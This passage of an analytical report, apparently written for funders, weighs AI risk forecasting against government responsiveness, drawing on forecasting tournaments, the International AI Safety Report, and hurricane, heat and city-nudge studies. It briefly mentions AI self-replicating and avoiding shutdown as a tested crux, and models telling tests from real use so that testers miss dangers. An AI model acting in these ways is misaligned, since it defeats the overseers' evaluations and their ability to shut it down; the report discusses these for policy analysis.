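Rosenberg and colleagues would reply that finding out where people disagree is useful in itself. They and the participants proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions mostly due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. A good crux concerns an event that has a fair chance of happening and would change beliefs a lot. To show the size of effect they found, they describe a concerned participant who puts the long-run risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a one-in-five chance. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

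One of the best cruxes for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if testers found this, and the concerned participants would worry less if testers didn't. But even the answer to this question would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

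For a funder, the kind of question matters more than that 5%. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The response to the biology trial fits this. Good tests are therefore a better investment than another round of debate, though they won't help with everything. The concerned participants' main uncertainties were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and progress on it wouldn't necessarily persuade the sceptics.

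Scientists in other fields also seldom convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many gained a better idea of when each theory holds.

Governments may not need agreement on a probability. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". That is true of some measures but not others. Suppose an existential catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a measure would remove 1% of the risk, and preventing one death is worth $5 million, the figure used in the biological example. At the median sceptic's 0.12%, the measure is worth up to $480 billion. At the concerned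 group's 20%, it is worth up to $80 trillion. The two sides would disagree about a long worldwide halt to AI development if its cost fell between those sums, but both should support emergency powers and better testing, which cost far less.

The sceptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. At the lowest estimate, the same measure is worth only $400 million, so even the sceptics would disagree with each other about large programmes.

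Convergence Analysis, a research group, concluded from the tournament that planners should add scenario planning to forecasting. Planners would test each strategy in several plausible futures, then ask forecasters only about the differences between those futures that affect which strategy to choose. This uses forecasters' time better than asking them for one overall probability of doom.

### Closer agreement on smaller harms

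Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about smaller harms that may come sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its panel's estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event happened by 2050, there was a 50% chance of it happening by 2035, which implies an overall chance of about one in three by 2035.

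The question covers accidents as well as misuse. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They less often expected transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Agreement is also easier when the threshold is only 50 deaths, and a shared median can hide wide disagreement within each group. Both groups have underestimated AI progress before, so they could agree and still be wrong.

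Still, disagreement between experts and superforecasters can hardly explain why governments are slow to prepare for cyberattacks and infrastructure failures. When forecasters do disagree, an official can take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the median was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, even though the tournament's participants hadn't persuaded each other.

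### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments have also tried to establish common ground by backing a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. More than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed.

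1. Outside specialists comment on early drafts of each part.
2. An advisory panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate, comments on the combined draft. So do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.
3. The writers decide which comments to accept. They have full discretion over the content.

Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat. The panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies. The published list includes China but not the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based.

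This agreement is limited. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations and doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. These terms probably make it easier for rival governments to take part, but they also let a government support the whole process without promising to do anything.

Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The 2026 edition of the report added scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make the range of outcomes clearer.

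The dilemma is real for expensive measures, but the cost-loss rule largely removes it for cheap ones, because they are worth taking long before the evidence is conclusive. In 2025, for example, several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Better evidence may also become harder to get. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A long review process adds further delay. The report's February edition stated that AI could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured a task length of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview at 80% reliability. The two figures may not use the same definition of reliable, but an official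 who relied on the February edition would have had a very outdated estimate by summer.

### What governments have done with it

Governments' support for the International AI Safety Report is easier to document than any action they took because of it. They commissioned it, nominated experts and provided staff, and India planned to showcase it at its AI summit. The first edition came out in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, where governments could have used it. Leicht counts the failure of those summits among the AI safety movement's setbacks.

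Bengio and colleagues list two relevant changes since the report's first edition. Twelve companies published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions began turning some voluntary practices into law. They do not attribute either change to that edition, and companies and legislators had other reasons to act, including the progress of AI itself.

The assessment has influenced how people describe the problem. For example, Wilkinson and colleagues use its three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) in their paper for Chatham House, a British policy institute. A shared vocabulary could save time in a crisis, but no one has shown that it has made a government act sooner. Funders could find out by asking officials, before and after each edition, which decisions they were considering and what changed.

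### Chatham House's case that politics is the obstacle

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that efforts to govern AI internationally had failed "not due to a lack of foresight". They blame the politics and economics of AI, which they think make binding agreement almost impossible for several reasons:

- The United States has little reason to restrict its own industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses.
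- China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.
- Middle-sized powers want access to advanced AI and fear that strict rules would cost them growth.
- International institutions lack enforcement powers and technical staff.

Britain illustrates the third problem. Its government helps run the international assessment and had promised AI regulation, but Wilkinson and colleagues say it has concentrated on attracting American investment instead. A more accurate assessment wouldn't remove the government's motive to seek that investment.

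However, some of their evidence points to a lack of knowledge. They write that allies and rivals disagree over basic facts, that governments differ radically over how important AI will be, and that the consequences of failing to govern it are poorly understood. They also find diplomats largely unaware of what AI means for their work. Credible forecasts could reduce these problems. Their argument is strongest on the United States and China, whose interests would conflict even if the two countries agreed on every fact.

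Governments can still act alone despite the deadlock over treaties. On 12 June, the US government used export-control powers to order the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Acting this way suits national advantage as well as safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The June order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

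Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid international progress only after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety rules, the financial crisis of 2007–08 to stricter requirements for banks, and the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017 to stronger national cyber authorities. They also warn that a crisis doesn't guarantee good rules, citing the disjointed international response to COVID-19. Their examples can't show how often a crisis leads to lasting rules, because most of them are cases where it did.

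They would prepare for a crisis by:

- drafting treaties that countries can adopt quickly, with agreed red lines;
- giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, the money for it, and defined conditions for using emergency powers;
- building ways to shut down models, limit failures and distribute repairs;
- arranging private channels between governments and between experts;
- improving how companies share information about their models with governments;
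- planning how to explain a crisis to the public without causing panic.

Drafting treaties and arranging contacts should be cheap compared with staffing an institute around the clock, so donors could start with those. The measures on the list also require some forecasting and testing, because somebody has to forecast what kind of crisis the draft treaty should cover, and the conditions for emergency powers depend on reliable tests. Wilkinson and colleagues also want more investment in evaluation and monitoring.

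### What happens when people learn that scientists agree

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested whether telling people about scientific agreement on climate change alters their views. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, they showed some of more than 10,000 participants a message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Those participants' estimates of how many scientists agree became more accurate by nearly half a standard deviation. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and their worry by about a twentieth. The message didn't directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

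The effect on people's own beliefs was roughly a fifth or less of the effect on what they thought scientists believed, and there was no clear direct effect on policy support. The participants were members of the public who read one message online. Ministers who receive repeated briefings might respond differently, and small changes in public belief could still matter over time.

The message worked better on people who hadn't heard it before or who badly underestimated the consensus. There might therefore be more room to correct public beliefs about AI than about climate change, since the public's estimate of the likelihood of a major AI harm event was about half that of the experts. A campaign could accurately say that experts and superforecasters agree such an event is more likely than not by 2050, but it couldn't claim agreement about extinction, because they disagree about that.

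### What makes officials believe a warning

Research on warnings of war deals more directly with the problem of persuading officials. In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto ask why governments accept some warnings of violent conflict and ignore others. They think the usual explanation, that leaders lack political will, leaves out too much. A warning is an attempt to persuade, and its success depends partly on the source's track record and relationship with the recipient, and on whether the warning includes an action the recipient can take.

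The International AI Safety Report has close ties to governments because they choose its advisory panel, though this helps less with governments that don't take part. It is too new to have much of a track record. Its greatest weakness is that it recommends no specific policies, so an official who accepts every finding still has to decide what to do. The study of AI-enabled biological weapons did better on this point because it estimated the effect of a package of safeguards.

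More accurate forecasting can produce only some of these gains in credibility.

| What makes the warning more credible | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|
| A record of scored forecasts | Accuracy |
| A test that demonstrates the danger | Accuracy, through better measurement |
| An estimate of what a safeguard would achieve | Partly accuracy, partly presentation |
| A clear option for action | Presentation |
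| Writers whom governments and companies can't overrule | Independence |
| Reviewers whom the recipient chose | Trust |
| Respected colleagues who have changed their minds | Trust |

Rosenberg and colleagues found evidence for the last row. For both sides of the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes was whether that side's own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. If so, trust in peers can spread an accurate finding, but it could spread a mistaken one just as easily.

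The way a question is presented can also change the answers a great deal. In a survey the institute ran alongside the tournament, members of the public estimated extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody had tested that when the results came out. A government given a figure from such a survey should ask how the question was worded before paying for a more precise one.

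Forecasters can't quickly build a track record on long-range AI risk, however much funding they receive, because the next group of tournament questions doesn't resolve until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A funder who wants officials to trust warnings before 2030 could pay now for demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities, and for people to brief ministries and set out what each ministry could do.

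## Hurricanes and city governments: measured returns outside AI

Nobody has measured how much harm a little more spending on AI forecasts or on responding to warnings would prevent. In other fields, economists have estimated the value of more accurate hurricane and temperature forecasts and recorded how often local governments in the United States and Brazil act on research findings.

### What better hurricane forecasts saved

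Forecast errors tend to be largest for the most violent storms, so a simple comparison of good and bad forecasts would attribute wind damage to forecast errors. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, avoid this by comparing counties that had winds of similar strength but forecast errors of different sizes. Their data cover all 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States from 2005 to 2022. They rebuilt the official forecasts for the three days before each landfall and adjusted for rainfall, each county's usual losses, and differences between states in the same storm.

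Officials act on these forecasts. Counties with forecast winds above 30 metres per second, close to hurricane force, received about $36 million more from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for protective work, such as evacuations and temporary levees, than counties where forecasters expected almost no wind. Where the wind was 4–6 metres per second stronger than forecast, damage was $47 million higher per county than where the forecast was about right. An error of 8–10 metres per second, which occurred in fewer than one in fifty observations, added more than $220 million. The counties had similar winds, so the likely reason for the extra damage is that people who expected a weaker storm did less to protect themselves.

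To put a price on accuracy, Molina and Rudik estimate how costs rise with the square of the forecast error. In counties with hurricane-force winds, each extra unit of squared error adds about $5.5 million in damage and rebuilding. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors (their typical size), the average squared error is σ², so errors cost about 5.5σ² million dollars. Reducing σ slightly is therefore worth

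2 × 5.5 × σ

million dollars per metre per second. At the average σ of 1.4, that is about $15 million for each such county in each hurricane. In counties with weaker winds, they found no measurable benefit.

The formula doesn't require data on what people spent on protection because it assumes they already spend up to the point where another dollar of protection prevents a dollar of damage. At that point, small changes in spending don't change the combined cost of protection and damage. This assumption is doubtful for county governments because FEMA typically pays at least 75% of eligible protective costs, so a county may buy too much protection.

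In 2007, after two disastrous seasons, the US government started a project to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in forecast wind speed had been shrinking by about 0.4% a year and then began to shrink by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik calculate that this faster progress reduced the total cost of later hurricanes by 19%, or $2 billion per hurricane. The project's budget from 2009 to 2019 was about $250 million, an eighth of the saving from one average hurricane.

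This ratio overstates the project's return, because forecasts also improved thanks to satellites, aircraft and computers that other budgets paid for. A stricter comparison counts the National Weather Service's whole budget, about $1 billion a year, as the cost of this one improvement. The total from 2007 to 2022 is then $16 billion, compared with about $52 billion saved across 26 hurricanes. The savings are still well above the cost, although including satellites would add something to it.

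The estimate has changed a good deal between drafts. In 2022, Molina and Rudik put the saving since 2009 at 5%, or hundreds of millions of dollars per hurricane. In December 2023, they put it at 19% and $5 billion, and another version has 23% and $2 billion. The exact return is uncertain, but even at the lowest estimate, the savings would have repaid the project within a few storms.

Most of the improvement also came early. According to *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the average error fell steeply after 2007 to around 10 miles per hour by 2013, and has since stayed between 9 and 13. A dollar spent on accuracy in 2015 may therefore have bought much less than one spent in 2008, a difference the average return since 2007 doesn't show.

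### Temperature forecasts and deaths

In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) studied how errors in next-day temperature forecasts affect deaths. They matched all deaths in the mainland United States from 2005 to 2017 with the forecasts issued the day before, and separated the effect of a wrong forecast from the effect of the temperature itself.

Shrader and colleagues found that forecasts that were too mild increased deaths, while forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce them. This matters because accuracy saves lives only if the effects of the two errors don't cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hot day brings ten deaths with an accurate forecast, 13 with one that is too mild and ten with one that is too extreme. If the two errors are equally common, inaccurate forecasts average 11.5 deaths, so accurate ones would save 1.5 lives a day. If forecasts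 that were too extreme instead cut deaths to seven, the errors would average out at ten deaths, and more accurate forecasts would not reduce deaths.

They estimate that halving the errors would save 2,200 lives a year. The net value of this improvement would be $2.1 billion a year, only about a tenth of the value of the lives saved, because people bear costs when they act on a forecast. For instance, a hospital that brings in extra staff before a heatwave has to pay them. Valuing AI forecasts by the harm they might avert, without subtracting the cost of the response, could likewise make them look ten times as valuable as they are.

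The National Weather Service costs about $1 billion a year, but that pays for all its forecasts, and nobody knows how much it would cost to halve the errors in its temperature forecasts. The service could roughly triple its spending to halve them and still break even, counting only the benefit from fewer deaths.

A follow-up study in 2026 asked professional weather forecasters how much accuracy was likely to improve, according to Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026). *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* compares their central expectation with slower progress. Under high warming, achieving the expected improvement would avoid 2,600 deaths a year, and the benefit would exceed $30 billion a year by 2100. To achieve it, the forecasters would spend money on better weather models, more observations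 near the ground, computing power and skilled meteorologists.

### A response system that already existed

All of these returns depended on more than accuracy. When hurricane forecasts improved, the United States already had evacuation plans, emergency managers, shelters and a federal agency to pay for protective work. A liaison team connects officials with the forecasters at the National Hurricane Center. The public had received official hurricane forecasts since the late 1800s and was used to relying on them.

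The federal response was improving in the same years. Molina and Rudik note that presidents rarely declared an emergency before a hurricane's landfall until Katrina and Rita in 2005, and that they have done so much more often since. These declarations let FEMA authorise protective spending while the storm is still at sea. Some of the $2 billion per hurricane may depend on this change, because an accurate forecast is worth more to officials who can spend money on it before the storm arrives.

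In their formula, if nobody acted on forecasts, errors would have no effect on damage, so the $5.5 million would be zero and perfect accuracy would be worth nothing.

The value of temperature forecasts depends less on government, since anyone can turn on the air conditioning or postpone a run. Shrader and colleagues found that electricity use and people's daily activities respond to the forecast, and that official extreme-heat warnings contribute little to their estimates. Most warnings about AI lack this large advantage, because people can't protect themselves without waiting for government to act.

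Molina and Rudik also compare the savings from better forecasts since 2007 with an earlier study's estimate of how much ideal long-term investment in protection would reduce the storm damage added by climate change. The forecast savings are about half as large. The comparison leaves out the cost of that investment, so it doesn't show which is better value. Molina and Rudik think accurate forecasts are especially important in the United States because the country has invested so little in long-term protection.

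### When American cities adopt what worked

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied whether officials act on good evidence. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities worked with a consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team, to run 73 randomised trials of "nudges", small changes to a message meant to encourage people to act. One city, for example, tested a simpler letter to people with unpaid traffic fines. The researchers later asked every department involved whether it had kept using the version from the trial.

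Cities adopted a tested nudge after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%), even though adoption should have been easy. The changes were cheap, the evidence came from each city's own residents, and staff had cleared legal and political objections before the trials began.

| Comparison | Adoption in the first group | Adoption in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative result; statistically significant positive result | 25% | 30% |
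| Effect in the smallest third; effect in the largest third | 17% | 38% |
| Smaller city; larger city | 22% | 32% |
| Staff contact had left; staff contact was still there | 19% | 33% |
| New message; message the city already sent | 12% | 67% |

Existing routines mattered far more than anything else. If the city was already sending a letter before the trial, staff only had to change the wording, but if the letter was created for the trial, somebody had to find the time and people to keep sending it, and usually nobody did. Researchers and practitioners who predicted the results expected a gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups, but the actual gap was 55.

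The cities did not choose at random which messages would be new, so something other than newness could explain part of the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern within individual cities, so differences in how well cities are run are unlikely to explain it. The pattern also held for online messages, so printing and postage costs don't explain it either. The researchers can't rule out that officials had more faith in the measures that modified existing letters.

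Their evidence that strong results matter little is weaker. Only about 16 trials had negative results and 33 had significant positive ones, and with groups that small, the true difference in adoption could easily be 20 percentage points instead of five. Adoption also rose with the size of the effect, though this could be chance. So stronger evidence may have helped somewhat, but an existing routine almost certainly helped much more.

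Years later, 14 of the 15 staff who mentioned the results recalled them correctly. DellaVigna and colleagues also surveyed city employees about what would help them adopt successful nudges. Employees ranked having their leaders make adoption a priority above money, staff and training, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful. Because so many good measures lapsed, the cities got only about a third of the improvement available to them.

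This is hard to reconcile with the hope that better evidence alone will produce action. The officials had helped design the trials and had good reason to trust them, but they had no instruction to continue and no process for doing so.

### When telling mayors was enough

Information alone did change policy in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. They placed more value on studies with larger samples, so they cared about the quality of the evidence.

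In the second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters to taxpayers work. This raised the chance that their municipalities would use the letters by ten percentage points. DellaVigna and colleagues report that 36% of the municipalities in the experiment were using the letters a year later, so ten points is a large effect for a briefing.

The difference from the American cities probably comes from what officials already knew. The American officials had seen the results of their own trials, so telling them again would have added little. Many Brazilian mayors presumably hadn't heard of the research. Hjort and colleagues conclude that a lack of information may help explain why governments fail to adopt effective policies.

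The action was also unusually easy, because a reminder letter is cheap and simple and, unlike disaster preparation, should produce results while the mayor who approved it is still in office. Even for letters, existing routines may have mattered. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the information had a larger effect in cities that already sent some kind of letter, though they caution that another model could also explain this.

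The experiment supports paying people to deliver existing findings to officials, which is different from paying for more accurate forecasts. Delivery is likely to work best when officials can act on the findings straight away.

### The results in the cost-loss model

The next table uses the invented values from the first worked example and changes only responsiveness. The 90% responsiveness for hurricanes is an assumption, since Molina and Rudik didn't measure it.

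| Chance that officials act | Gain from ten more points of hit rate | Gain from ten more points of responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, as for new messages in US cities | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 27%, as for all the US trials | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 67%, as for existing messages in US cities | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 90%, assumed for hurricanes | 0.52 | 0.39 |

When responsiveness is 90%, accuracy is the better investment per point, as the hurricane results would suggest. When it is 12%, a point of responsiveness adds more than five times as much value as a point of hit rate. Even a perfect hit rate would then raise the total value only from 0.47 to 0.67, while raising responsiveness to 67% with the same forecasts would raise it to 2.60.

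Adopting a letter isn't the same as acting on a warning, so these percentages aren't suitable for a real budget. The city study doesn't give the cost of creating a routine where none exists, but it suggests that an organisation can raise responsiveness cheaply by attaching a new measure to something it already does. For example, asking agencies to install urgent security fixes sooner changes a process they already run, whereas a procedure for shutting down a rogue AI model would have no existing process to build on.

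### What does not carry over to AI

Hurricanes return every year, and forecasters soon learn how far off their forecasts were. The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours during a storm and uses its errors from the previous five years to estimate the next one's uncertainty. Forecasters of an AI-enabled epidemic have no such record. Even for cyberattacks, which are common, errors from five years ago would be of little use for models whose abilities double within months. Molina and Rudik's method needs both a typical error and many examples of what errors cost, so it can't yet put a value on AI forecasts.

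Large uncertainty about AI is not enough to make reducing it valuable. In the hurricane formula, an improvement is worth more when uncertainty (σ) is higher, and Molina and Rudik expect better forecasts to become more valuable if climate change makes hurricanes harder to predict. But the formula multiplies σ by the cost of errors, which is zero if nobody acts on the forecasts.

The measured benefits also come from forecasts made one to three days ahead, when people know which town to evacuate. Molina and Rudik cite research finding that seasonal hurricane forecasts don't seem to affect prices in options markets, where traders have money at stake. Many AI forecasts are about events years away and don't specify a place or date, so they are more like the seasonal forecasts.

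Unlike a hurricane, a criminal who finds one hospital protected can attack another. If half of the losses averted in the worked example reappear elsewhere, the share averted falls from 60% to 30%, and the benefit of acting on every warning falls from 3.88 to 1.78. Accuracy and responsiveness both lose value, so adaptive opponents aren't automatically a reason to favour spending on response. They are a reason to favour defences that work against many kinds of attack and to keep some details of forecasts private, since a published forecast could show attackers where nobody is preparing. Accidents and software errors involve no opponent, so the hurricane results are a somewhat better guide to those.

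Adoption could well be lower than the cities' 27% for responses to AI-enabled threats, because these will often cost more than changing a letter and will face opponents the nudges never had. But an emergency can get leaders' attention in a way that a letter about traffic fines can't, and city employees wanted their leaders' attention more than anything else.

Attacks on software flaws are the AI-enabled threat most like hurricanes, because criminals exploit new flaws all the time and investigators can often establish which ones they used. A security agency could publish forecasts of which flaws attackers will use next, then record which organisations installed the fixes and what the others lost. Within a few years, economists might have enough data to estimate what better forecasts are worth. They couldn't do the same for an engineered pandemic, because it may happen once or never.
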